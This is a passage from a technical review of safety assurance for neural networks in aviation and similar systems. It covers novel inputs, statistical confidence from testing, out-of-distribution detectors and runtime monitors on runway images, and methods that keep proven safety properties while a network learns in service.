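The York claim is therefore plausible for small controllers, especially those built from rules. For image classifiers and large language models, no current method recovers enough of the network's stored knowledge to support the claim.

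An experiment could settle the dispute for controllers of a given size. One team would train realistic engine controllers and plant hazards in some of them, avoiding any that the usual list of properties would catch. A second team would extract rules, prove that they hold and are exhaustive, and carry out the York analysis without knowing what was planted. A third team would have the same networks, a verifier and the usual hazard list, but no extracted rules.

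If the second team found nearly all the planted hazards and the third team found few, that would be strong evidence that reading the rules works. If the second team could not produce an exhaustive set of rules short enough to analyse, the claim would fail for ordinary networks of that size. If it had such a set but still missed many hazards, better extraction would not help, because the weak point would be the human analysis. The test would need many hazards to be convincing, because even if the second team found all of 30 planted hazards, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

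## What can be assured about inputs never seen in certification

Engineers who cannot fully interpret a network, or prove its properties over wide ranges of inputs, have to rely on tests for evidence of how it will behave on novel inputs. How much they can conclude from a test depends on why the input is novel.

### Three ways an input can be novel

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that works only during take-off. Its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it must work, covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet. A take-off at Mach 0.21 from a runway at 4,370 feet is inside this domain even if nobody trained or tested the network on those exact values. The network is supposed to handle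 such inputs by generalising.

An input can also lie outside the domain. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so a domain defined for lighter aircraft excludes them. A simple speed check can detect such inputs and hand the task to something other than the network.

The most difficult inputs lie inside the domain as written but differ from the data in a way nobody listed. The take-off domain includes speed and altitude but not air temperature. At the same true airspeed, the Mach number is about 5 per cent lower at 30 °C than at 0 °C, so a network trained only on cold days might respond wrongly on a hot day to a speed and altitude that look ordinary. Kaakai and colleagues call such data "novelty" and warn that monitoring in operation may not detect them. Engineers would have included the missing parameter in the domain if they had known to measure it.

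| Novel input | Example | What a hazard analysis can name in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain but never sampled | An untested combination of speed and altitude | The region, and the harm from a wrong output there, but not which inputs cause one |
| Outside the domain | A take-off at Mach 0.5 | The boundary, and a safe response to crossing it |
| Inside the domain as written, with an unlisted difference | Hot air, when the domain omits temperature | The harm from a wrong output, but not the cause |

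The analyst can therefore name the harmful output in all three cases, because "too much thrust" is a hazard whatever caused it. Identifying the cause is harder. The analyst can look for parameters the domain might have left out and list each one found, but nobody can show that the list is complete.

For inputs inside the domain, engineers can make a coverage argument. They list the parameters, divide their ranges and check that the data reach every part. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from York, shows where this can fail, using the example of a car that reads European traffic signs. A rare European sign may appear in too few training images. The network may also fail to learn a well-represented sign because the engineers chose the training settings that gave the best average score. A Chinese sign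 is outside the domain. If the car has to drive anywhere in the world, however, every sign is inside the domain and the coverage argument has to include them all.

Even a narrow domain can be hard to match with data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked 12,212 synthetic training images of runways against limits on an approaching aircraft's position and attitude. Only about 64 per cent were inside the limits.

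### What 3,000 tests without a failure show

If a network fails each test with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1 per cent, the chance of passing 3,000 tests is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So if the network passes all 3,000, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. When a network passes every test, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent.

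Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and by the same calculation engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to support it. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours. A failure rate per test must be converted to a rate per hour before it can be compared with this limit. If the network faces a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours and fails in 0.1 per cent of them, it fails about once in a million hours, which is still 1,000 times too often. Other safeguards could provide the remaining thousandfold reduction, but engineers would need evidence for those too.

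The tests also have to be independent. A camera taking ten images a second produces 3,000 images of a runway in five minutes, and a network that cannot recognise that runway will probably fail on most of them. Dario and colleagues kept images of the same runway together when they divided their data because such images are similar. Their main test set has 2,212 images but only 79 runways. If success depended entirely on the runway, a perfect score would amount to 79 tests and support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3.7 per cent.

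The result applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, points out that if a system operates mostly in a region the data cover poorly, the error can be arbitrarily large.

Suppose a network never fails in clear air but fails 5 per cent of the time in fog, and 1 per cent of the tests are foggy. Its failure rate across this mix is 0.05 per cent, so the claim of "below 0.1 per cent" is true. Only 30 of the 3,000 tests are foggy, so the network has about a one in five chance of passing them all. If the operator then moves it to an airport where half the landings are in fog, it fails 2.5 per cent of the time and the claim no longer holds.

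### Adjusting for a known change in conditions

Engineers can sometimes correct for such a change without new tests. O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, ran 100,000 tests of a network that moves a simulated robot towards a goal while avoiding an obstacle. They spread the tests evenly over the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the distance to the goal. The robot succeeded in 90.35 per cent of the tests, failed harmlessly in 4.18 per cent and hit the obstacle in 5.47 per cent.

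They divided the conditions into 1,000 cells and measured the failure rate in each. The predicted rate in new conditions is then

predicted rate = (share of operation in cell 1 × failure rate in cell 1) + … + (share in cell 1,000 × failure rate in cell 1,000)

All the collisions happened when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away. If every goal in operation were closer than 30 inches, the predicted collision rate would be zero. If the goals were spread evenly between 30 and 50 inches and nothing else changed, it would be about 13.7 per cent.

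This method works only if engineers know every variable that affects the outcome and how often each value will occur, so it cannot account for a difference they haven't listed. It also leaves few tests for each cell, 100 on average, and 100 successes support only a failure rate below about 3 per cent. If operation moved entirely into one cell, the engineers would have only that cell's tests as evidence. Images are harder still, because countless pixel patterns can show the same tree in the rain. O'Brien and colleagues leave images to future work.

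Simulation can reduce the number of tests needed to find rare failures. Dietterich describes how Moss, Kochenderfer and others searched for conditions in which a runway detector fails. About 57 per cent of the samples they chose were in failure regions, compared with 0.6 per cent of random ones. They then estimated the normal failure rate at about 0.58 per cent by weighting each sample by how likely it was in operation. This estimate depends on having those likelihoods right.

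### Adding operating experience

A Bayesian argument starts from the confidence that design work and earlier checks have already justified, then updates it with experience in service. This initial confidence is usually the weak part of the argument, because specifying a full probability distribution over failure rates requires more assumptions than anyone can defend. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) ask the assessor for only a partial belief, then calculate with the worst distribution consistent with that belief. This method is called conservative Bayesian inference.

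Suppose proofs and training records make an assessor 90 per cent confident that a network fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and the requirement is once in 1,000. In the worst case, the 90 per cent sits exactly at one in 10,000 and the other 10 per cent just above one in 1,000. After n demands without a failure, the confidence that the network meets the requirement is

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

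This reaches 95 per cent confidence after about 830 demands, whereas tests alone would need 3,000. The saving comes entirely from a strong initial belief, and an assessor who started with 50 per cent confidence would need about 3,270.

Operating without failures adds little confidence that a network meets aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. If an assessor is already 90 per cent confident that the network fails no more than once in 10 billion hours, 10 million hours without a failure would raise confidence that it meets the limit only from 90 to 90.1 per cent. Almost all the confidence comes from the design evidence, which is disputed for neural networks.

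Zhao and colleagues also assume independent demands, a frozen network and a constant mix of conditions. They think dependence between demands matters little when failures are rare, though they want more research on it. They call changes in the mix a major challenge for every argument based on field experience. An extension of the method may eventually cover networks that learn in service.

### How a detector scores an unfamiliar input

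These calculations fail when inputs come from a new distribution, so engineers can add a detector that tries to recognise such inputs and triggers a fallback. Dietterich describes two basic scores for detecting them. One is the distance from the input to the nearest training example. The other is −log P(x), where P is a probability density fitted to the training data, so an unlikely input gets a high score. Distances between raw pixels are not useful for images, so detectors usually compare features that a network has learned or measure simple properties such as brightness.

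Engineers can set the threshold by scoring ordinary inputs held out of training and choosing a value that only, say, 1 per cent exceed. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but rejects more ordinary ones. The table shows this trade-off for invented scores that are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for ordinary inputs and 2 for unfamiliar ones.

| Threshold | Ordinary inputs rejected | Unfamiliar inputs missed |
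|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 24% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 63% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 86% |

Researchers often summarise a detector by the chance that it scores a random unfamiliar input higher than a random ordinary one. Here that chance is 92 per cent, but at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent the detector misses nearly two-thirds of unfamiliar inputs.

This summary figure also depends heavily on the test design. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates detectors for systems that learn by trial and error. The gain from considering the system's actions appeared about ten times as large in the pilot test as in the main evaluation. The paper also recommends testing on families of anomalies that developers have not seen, because they can tune a detector to a public test set.

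A detector cannot separate inputs that look the same in the features it uses. In an experiment that Dietterich describes, a network learned six classes of image and then received images from four others. The network placed many of the new images among the clusters for known classes because it had learned only the features it needed to tell those six apart. Training on much broader data should help, but Dietterich says that no method can be guaranteed to detect all novelty.

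### Detectors tested on runway images

Dario and colleagues trained a small network to find runways, using 6,410 images of 22 runways, and tested it on 79 others. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately or drew an extra box. They then added three monitors:

- A design-domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude.
- An out-of-distribution monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejects an image if any value is extreme compared with the training images.
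- An internal monitor compares the network's features with those it produced for correct detections in training.

The figures are percentages of all 2,212 test images.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Design domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

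The three monitors catch largely different errors, so there is good reason to combine them. But together they still miss about half the errors and reject three correct results for every error they catch. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these leave a system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

The researchers also degraded the images with fog, noise, brightness and two kinds of blur, each at three levels. The design-domain monitor cannot detect this degradation because the aircraft's recorded position does not change. Even with the lightest noise, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected almost every image. It caught all the errors but also rejected the 68 per cent of images that the network had handled correctly.

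Medium "frosted" blur had the opposite result. It nearly doubled the network's errors, from 20.2 to 38.6 per cent of images. The out-of-distribution monitor caught errors on only 6.0 per cent of images and missed them on 32.7 per cent. It rejected 19.4 per cent of the blurred images and 19.1 per cent of the originals, so it hardly responded to the blur. Presumably the blur left the four measured properties within their usual ranges. Adding the internal monitor still left undetected errors on 27.5 per cent of images.

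These tests used synthetic images, a small network and a deliberately simple detector. A better detector might catch this blur, but it would still need testing on changes its designers had not thought of.

### Where EASA and Daedalean place the detector

Cima and colleagues make the detector part of the safety argument for the network. Their performance guarantee holds only if both the development data and the operational inputs are independent samples from the same operating space. Engineers can check the development data before certification, but the operational inputs arrive during flight, when only a detector can check them.

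Engineers are asked to calculate the probability that an out-of-distribution input gets past the detector, because the guarantee doesn't cover the network's output in that case. Suppose unfamiliar inputs arrive once in 1,000 flight hours and the detector misses 10 per cent, so that one gets through every 10,000 hours. To keep the rate of catastrophic failures to 10⁻⁹ per hour, the engineers would have to show that no more than one in 100,000 of the missed inputs leads to catastrophe, and they have no test data for those inputs.

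The detector also needs a simplified input, because a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, far too many for standard statistical tests. Engineers reduce these to a few values, either by using listed parameters such as altitude, time of day and contrast, or by training a network to compress the image and reconstruct it. If these values are abnormal, the image is too, but some abnormal images still produce normal values, as the frosted blur probably did.

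For traffic detection, Cima and colleagues suggest measuring brightness and contrast in separate parts of the image. A black helicopter can disappear against a dark hillside even when the image as a whole has normal contrast. Brightening a dark image does not solve the problem, because the camera may never have recorded the missing detail.

### Whether bounds make detection unnecessary

A controller whose output is safe for every possible input is also safe for unfamiliar ones. The output guarantee for fuzzy rules and proofs over input regions both offer something like this for small controllers. ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft, extends the idea to functions too complex to verify by pairing them with a trusted monitor and a recovery system. In the standard's example, the complex function is a human pilot, and the monitor and recovery system keep the aircraft from flying into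 the ground.

Cima and colleagues reply that recognising danger can be the hardest part of the task. If a monitor has to be about as complex as the network it checks, engineers would probably do better to put that complexity into the network. They therefore want the network, its tracker and its detector to meet a high assurance level together, and adding an outside limiter could not lower that level. EASA does not recognise the ASTM standard as an accepted means of compliance.

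This objection is decisive for a traffic detector because no range check can verify its answers. Engineers can say which of a fuel controller's commands are dangerous without interpreting a scene, so the objection is much weaker there.

Bounds on a controller can also fail if the engineers left out a relevant variable. Suppose 24 units of fuel is a safe maximum, and the operator switches to a fuel that releases 10 per cent more heat. Now 24 units heat the turbine as much as 26.4 units of the old fuel did. The command is still within its bound, and a detector that checks only demand and engine speed may find nothing unusual. A monitor that measures turbine temperature would catch the problem, because it measures the hazard directly.

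The same is true of some perception tasks. Cima and colleagues cite an aircraft that taxis using a network to find the runway's centre line. A separate monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show that it has strayed too far. The system also had an out-of-distribution detector, but its designers did not trust the detector to enforce safety. So the dispute depends more on whether engineers can measure the hazard without recognising the scene than on whether a network controls or perceives.

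### Evidence that would settle the dispute

For control, engineers could test whether bounds are enough by running a bounded controller with its detector off while a separate team introduced changes the designers did not know about, such as a different fuel, a sticking vane or a sensor with readings in the wrong units. If the engine stayed within its limits as reliably as it does with the detector on, the bounds would be enough for changes of that kind. If hazards appeared that the detector would have caught, engineers would need both the bounds and the detector.

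O'Brien and colleagues added a safety function to their simulated robot that, in one example, reduced harmful failures by a factor of 700, while the robot still usually reached its goal. But they designed the function from the failures they had found in testing and evaluated it under the same testing conditions, so the result shows little about changes nobody expected.

For perception, the most useful evidence would be a detector's record on whole families of change that its developers had never seen. Thousands of images with the same blur count as little more than one such test. A detector would have to catch 29 representative families without a miss to support a claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that it misses fewer than 10 per cent of families. The runway study used only five families, so even if its detector had caught all of them, the true miss rate could have been as high as 45 per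 cent at the same confidence level.

The detector would also have to do this without rejecting so many ordinary images that the aircraft usually flew on the fallback. Someone who thinks bounds are enough for perception could instead test whether radar or satellite navigation reveals the network's errors on the same unfamiliar scenes, and count the errors that neither reveals.

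## Whether permitted learning preserves behaviour already shown to be safe

The York claim covers the certified network and every permitted adaptation, so learning in service must not undo behaviour that the engineers have shown to be safe. York's repeatability criterion also requires this.

Ordinary training does not ensure that a network preserves behaviour already shown to be safe. Networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, which *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) defines as a dramatic drop in performance on earlier tasks after an update on new data.

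### How a small correction has distant effects

Forgetting happens because the same weights produce the outputs for old and new inputs, as in the invented fuel unit example. Correcting the output for a new input can change the output for an old one by more than the correction itself. If a controller's output is wx + b and training raises only w to correct the output at x = 0.2, the output at x = 1 rises five times as much. In a network with several layers, a small change can also switch a hidden unit on or off for inputs very different from the new sample.

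Large models can also lose earlier abilities when they are trained on new data. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), training the language model Qwen3 on medical exam questions cut its accuracy on school maths problems by 32.5 percentage points. When the researchers selected training examples by their gradients, which show how strongly each example would change the weights, accuracy fell by only 2.5 points.

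*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) reports that changing a system's task can increase its measured safety violations even when the safety-relevant states stay the same. None of the existing methods tested in the paper handled this adequately.

### Methods that usually reduce forgetting

Replay mixes stored samples from earlier tasks into the new training data. It often works well, but it protects the old behaviour only as far as the stored samples represent it. Developers also may not be allowed to keep private medical data for replay.

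Other methods penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The best known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which in effect minimises

loss on new data + λ × [F₁(change in weight 1)² + F₂(change in weight 2)² + …]

where F estimates how important each weight was and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A penalty on weight changes discourages them but does not limit their size. Suppose a weight is 3, a value of 5 fits the new data best, and training minimises (w − 5)² + 9(w − 3)². The minimum is at w = 3.2. If the new data produce ten times as much loss, the first term becomes 10(w − 5)² and the minimum moves to about 4.05. If the highest safe value is 3.6, the same penalty keeps the weight within the safe range only in the first case. *On the Theory of Continual Learning* also identifies a regime in which networks behave almost like linear models and such a penalty only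 changes the effective training step size, without reducing forgetting.

Some methods rule out forgetting by giving each task its own part of the network. Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) object in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* that the system then has to know which task it faces. For example, an engine controller would have to recognise whether the engine was new or worn before choosing the right part, and a wrong choice would make the guarantee useless.

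### Proving that a property survives

Engineers can instead find a set of weight settings that all satisfy a safety property and restrict learning to that set. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set a locally invariant domain. The bounds on SCANN's fuzzy rules are a simple version of the same idea.

Suppose the output wx + b must never exceed 5 for any x from 0 to 1. If w is not negative, the output is highest at x = 1, where it equals w + b. The engineers could therefore allow w from 0 to 3.6 and b from 0 to 1.4, because the two upper limits add up to exactly 5. This proof covers every input in the range and every permitted combination of w and b, so it rules out the kind of interaction that made two individually acceptable changes to the fuel rules dangerous together.

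Training then proceeds as usual, except that after each update, projection moves the weights to the nearest point in the safe set. For a rectangular set, this means cutting any value that exceeds its limit back to that limit. If an update produces w = 3.9 and b = 1.2, the output could reach 5.1. Projection reduces w to 3.6 and leaves b at 1.2, which lowers the maximum output to 4.8. Projection works for any training data and any learning algorithm, so even a corrupted sample cannot push the output past the limit.

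Because the set is a rectangle, it excludes some safe settings, such as w = 3.9 with b = 1.0, which has a maximum of 4.9. The engineers could choose a rectangle with w up to 3.9 and b up to 1.1, but it would exclude other safe settings, such as w = 3.6 with b = 1.4. No rectangle can contain every safe combination without also including unsafe ones.

The largest rectangle is also not always the most useful. If the network currently has w = 3 and b = 1, the largest rectangle that contains this setting and excludes negative values allows w up to 3 and b up to 2. Its area is 6, compared with 5.04 for the original rectangle, but it leaves w no room to increase. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues encountered a similar problem. Their search kept finding larger sets, but some of the earlier sets performed best on the next task. They therefore save several sets during the search and project onto whichever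 one suits the new data.

For networks with more layers, software gives every weight a lower and an upper limit, calculates the range of each unit's output, and passes these ranges to the next layer. This takes at most about four times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network. The software then widens the limits on the weights as far as it can without the worst case violating the property.

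The range of possible outputs grows quickly with depth. In a chain of ten layers with one weight each, if every weight can lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the signal at the end can be anywhere from 0.35 to 2.59 times its original size. To keep it within about 10 per cent of its original size, each weight would have to stay within about 1 per cent of 1.0. In wider networks the calculation also overestimates the ranges, because it combines extremes that cannot occur together. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network can become effectively frozen.

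### Experiments on digits, images and text

Wołczyk and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on five pairs of handwritten digits in sequence. In one version, the network assigned each digit one of two labels without information about which pair it came from. Their method, which carries a guarantee, achieved an average accuracy of 77.8 per cent over all five pairs, compared with 64.6 per cent for ordinary training and 84.4 per cent for the best method without a guarantee. A network trained on all the pairs at once reached 99 per cent.

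In their example using pictures of clothing, the network was 95.3 per cent accurate after its first task. If the developer requires the safe set to preserve 95 per cent of that accuracy, accuracy on the first task cannot fall below about 90.5 per cent during later learning. However, the guarantee applies to the training images, and new images might differ from them.

Some later work gives a weaker guarantee. *HINT* (2024) uses a second network to generate ranges of weights for the first, and claims a guarantee against forgetting if the ranges for different tasks overlap and the regularisation is effective. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do not consider the method strictly sound, because it puts no hard constraints on the second network's weights.

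Their experiments show how much a safe set can reduce a network's flexibility. In a hard version of the digit test, a small convolutional network had to choose among all the digits it had seen so far. With a basic safe set, it reached only 20 per cent accuracy on its second task. When the researchers used some data from that task in advance to decide which weights to leave free, accuracy rose to 73 per cent, even though they had frozen 82.5 per cent of the weights. So a developer who can predict the next change can allow for it, much as in an approved change plan.

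For larger models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified updates only to the final part. For photographs, they trained an 18-layer network, then froze everything except the classifier at the end. For hate speech and for sentiment in several languages, they trained a single linear layer on numerical representations from commercial and open language models. These tests produced useful guarantees without much loss of performance, but they do not show that anyone can certify updates to a whole language model.

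The guarantees also concern average accuracy on a sample. The researchers give a formula for the error that sampling adds. With 1,000 independent samples and 95 per cent confidence, the allowance is

√(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 1,000)) ≈ 3.9 percentage points

Guaranteeing an average error below 10 per cent therefore requires the worst network in the safe set to get at most about 6.1 per cent of the samples wrong. This guarantee could be enough for a content filter, but a fuel controller's errors could all occur in hot engines, as with the rules that agreed with a controller on 99 per cent of samples. The wx + b example avoids this weakness because its proof covers every input. Engineers can also cover every input for larger networks by calculating with ranges of inputs and weights together, but the results will be even looser.

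### A guarantee for every listed state

In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) replace the average with a condition on every dangerous state. They tested this in small grid worlds, including one where a simulated agent crosses a frozen lake and must avoid holes in the ice. For each square from which at least one move could lead into a hole, they listed the safe moves. They then found a set of weights for which the network's preferred move is safe on every listed square, and clipped the weights to this set after each training step.

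A network can start choosing an unsafe move even as the total probability of safe moves rises. Suppose two of three moves are safe and the network gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, with 0.40 for the unsafe move. It chooses the first safe move because that is the most probable. If the probabilities change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the network now chooses the unsafe move. Anisimov and colleagues therefore require the total to exceed M / (1 + M), where M is the largest number of safe moves on any listed square. With two safe moves the threshold is two-thirds, which ensures that at least one of them is more probable than any unsafe move. This condition also rejects some safe networks.

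They trained the agent on one arrangement of holes, retrained it on another, and then checked whether it was still safe on the first. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Grid and method | Listed squares where the move is still safe | Safe episodes on the old task | Success on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| 4 × 4, EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
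| 4 × 4, safe set | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 × 8, ordinary retraining | 49% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 × 8, EWC | 79% | 12% | 100% |
| 8 × 8, safe set | 100% | 100% | 88% |

On the small grid, the guarantee did not reduce performance on the new task, but on the larger grid it lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points. The researchers used the same network size for both grids and think a larger network might do better.

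In the other grid world, the agent collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones. After ordinary retraining or EWC, it would have made an unsafe choice in about 7 per cent of the dangerous states. Every test episode on the old task was still safe because the agent never reached those states, so a developer who only ran the system would have found nothing wrong. A slightly different starting position might have exposed the problem.

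These networks had two hidden layers of 64 or 256 units, which is large enough for some controllers. But the method requires a finite list of states, and an engine's temperature and speed vary continuously.

Engineers can also calculate which weights training could produce, instead of restricting them. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes a method that tracks a range for each weight throughout training. These ranges cover the result of training on any dataset that differs from the original in at most k samples. If the final ranges lay inside a safe set, engineers would know that k bad samples could not make the network unsafe. They would not need to clip any weights, but they would have to know k.

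### Verifying the network again after each update

Developers can also let the network change freely and verify each new version before using it. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) formalises the problem of deciding whether a property proved for one version still holds after further training. It also considers whether the property still holds when the network is unchanged but its range of inputs has grown, as when an operator extends the operational design domain.

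A verifier can often reuse part of the earlier proof, because the case splits that worked for the old weights will often work for slightly different ones. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) used this to make verification 2.4 times faster on average, and up to 43 times faster. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) instead speeds up checking several related properties of the same network, which would help when each new version has a long list of requirements.

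These gains are too small for a network that learns continuously. The fastest verifier needed about two seconds for many ACAS Xu proofs, and in that time the learning networks on NASA's F-15 would have made 160 updates. Even a proof 43 times faster would take about as long as four updates. Clipping is much quicker because it only compares each weight with two limits. Most of the computation happens earlier, when the software calculates the safe set. In Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' timing test on two digit tasks, calculating the safe set took about 13 seconds, and the whole method took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

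Re-verification is practical for slow changes such as engine wear, because the controller can run the last proved version while a computer on the ground checks the next one. It also leaves the network more flexibility, since it would accept the setting w = 3.9, b = 1.0 that the rectangle excluded. Its main drawback is that a developer learns only after training whether the update is acceptable. If the proof fails or runs out of time, the old version has to stay in service.

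The two methods work well together. A network could learn within a safe set between checks, and when its weights reached the edge of that set, engineers could calculate a new one around them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do something similar with stored samples from earlier tasks, and the extra flexibility considerably improved their results on the harder digit tests.

### Properties that nobody stated

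A safe set protects only the properties that engineers used to define it. In the wx + b example, the permitted values include w = 0 and b = 0, which make the output always zero. This satisfies the upper limit of 5, but on an aircraft engine it would shut off the fuel.

The engineers could add a requirement that the output be at least 4 at x = 1. The set could then allow w from 3.0 to 3.6 and b from 1.0 to 1.4, which keeps the output at x = 1 between 4 and 5. But the area of the rectangle falls from 5.04 to 0.24, so the network loses about 95 per cent of its room to learn. Each further requirement shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that a long series of tasks could reduce the set to nothing, although their network could still learn at the end of a series of 20 image tasks.

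The apple experiment shows the same limitation. With the safe set, the agent never chose a poisoned apple on the old task, but its average reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91 because nobody had required it to keep collecting safe apples. The guarantee also covers only the old arrangement of apples. If the new task introduces new hazards, engineers have to list them and prove a new safe set before they can claim the agent avoids them.

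### Small changes that add up

A fixed safe set prevents many small updates from adding up to a violation. Even after a million updates, w cannot exceed 3.6. Gradual change is more dangerous when developers compare each version only with the one before it.

If a medical device detects 95 per cent of collapsed lungs, and its developer accepts any update that lowers this rate by no more than half a percentage point from the version it replaces, ten accepted updates could together reduce the rate to 90 per cent. Statisticians call this "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found in simulations that it regularly occurred under approval policies with no guarantee on their error rate. Two policies with such a guarantee controlled it without blocking many useful updates.

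A developer can prevent the simplest kind of creep by comparing every version with the original as well as the previous one. But errors can still accumulate over a series of statistical tests. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that statistical methods for controlling these errors assume that the data come from the same distribution throughout. A hospital that buys a new scanner breaks this assumption. The paper instead proposes software that repeatedly chooses among the available versions to keep the total risk over time low.

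### Safe commands that lead to an unsafe state

A limit on each output may not keep a system safe when the outputs affect later inputs. In the turbine example used earlier for control barrier functions, 22 units of fuel kept the temperature steady and each extra unit raised it by 2 °C per step. Suppose learning is not allowed to raise the command above 24 units. Starting at 880 °C, one command of 24 units is harmless, but six in a row bring the turbine to 904 °C, past its limit of 900 °C. A network that used to command 24 units only briefly could learn to sustain that command, and every command would still satisfy the proved property.

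Something similar happened with ACAS Xu. Its designers considered neural networks because they needed only about 3 megabytes of storage, compared with more than 2 gigabytes for the original lookup table, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). Most researchers then proved properties of single advisories, but Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed how the two aircraft would move over a sequence of advisories. They found the system unsafe even assuming perfect sensors, instant responses and another aircraft that flew only in a straight line.

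Engineers can deal with this by deriving the property from the behaviour of the whole system. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) describes earlier work that used the motion of the aircraft to find conditions on a network's inputs and outputs that make the complete system safe. For the turbine, with temperature T and no delay in warming, one such condition is

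fuel ≤ 22 + (900 − T) / 2

At 880 °C the condition permits up to 32 units, which would bring the turbine to exactly 900 °C, and at 900 °C it permits only 22. If the model of the turbine is correct and every network in the safe set satisfies the condition at every temperature up to 900 °C, no sequence of updates and commands can overheat the turbine.

Anisimov and colleagues do the same for the frozen lake by treating a move as unsafe if it could lead into a hole. If every square the agent can reach has a safe move, its whole path is safe. An engine would need a much longer list of states, which would multiply with each added quantity, as SCANN's rules did. Engineers would also have to prove that the controller was safe between the listed states.
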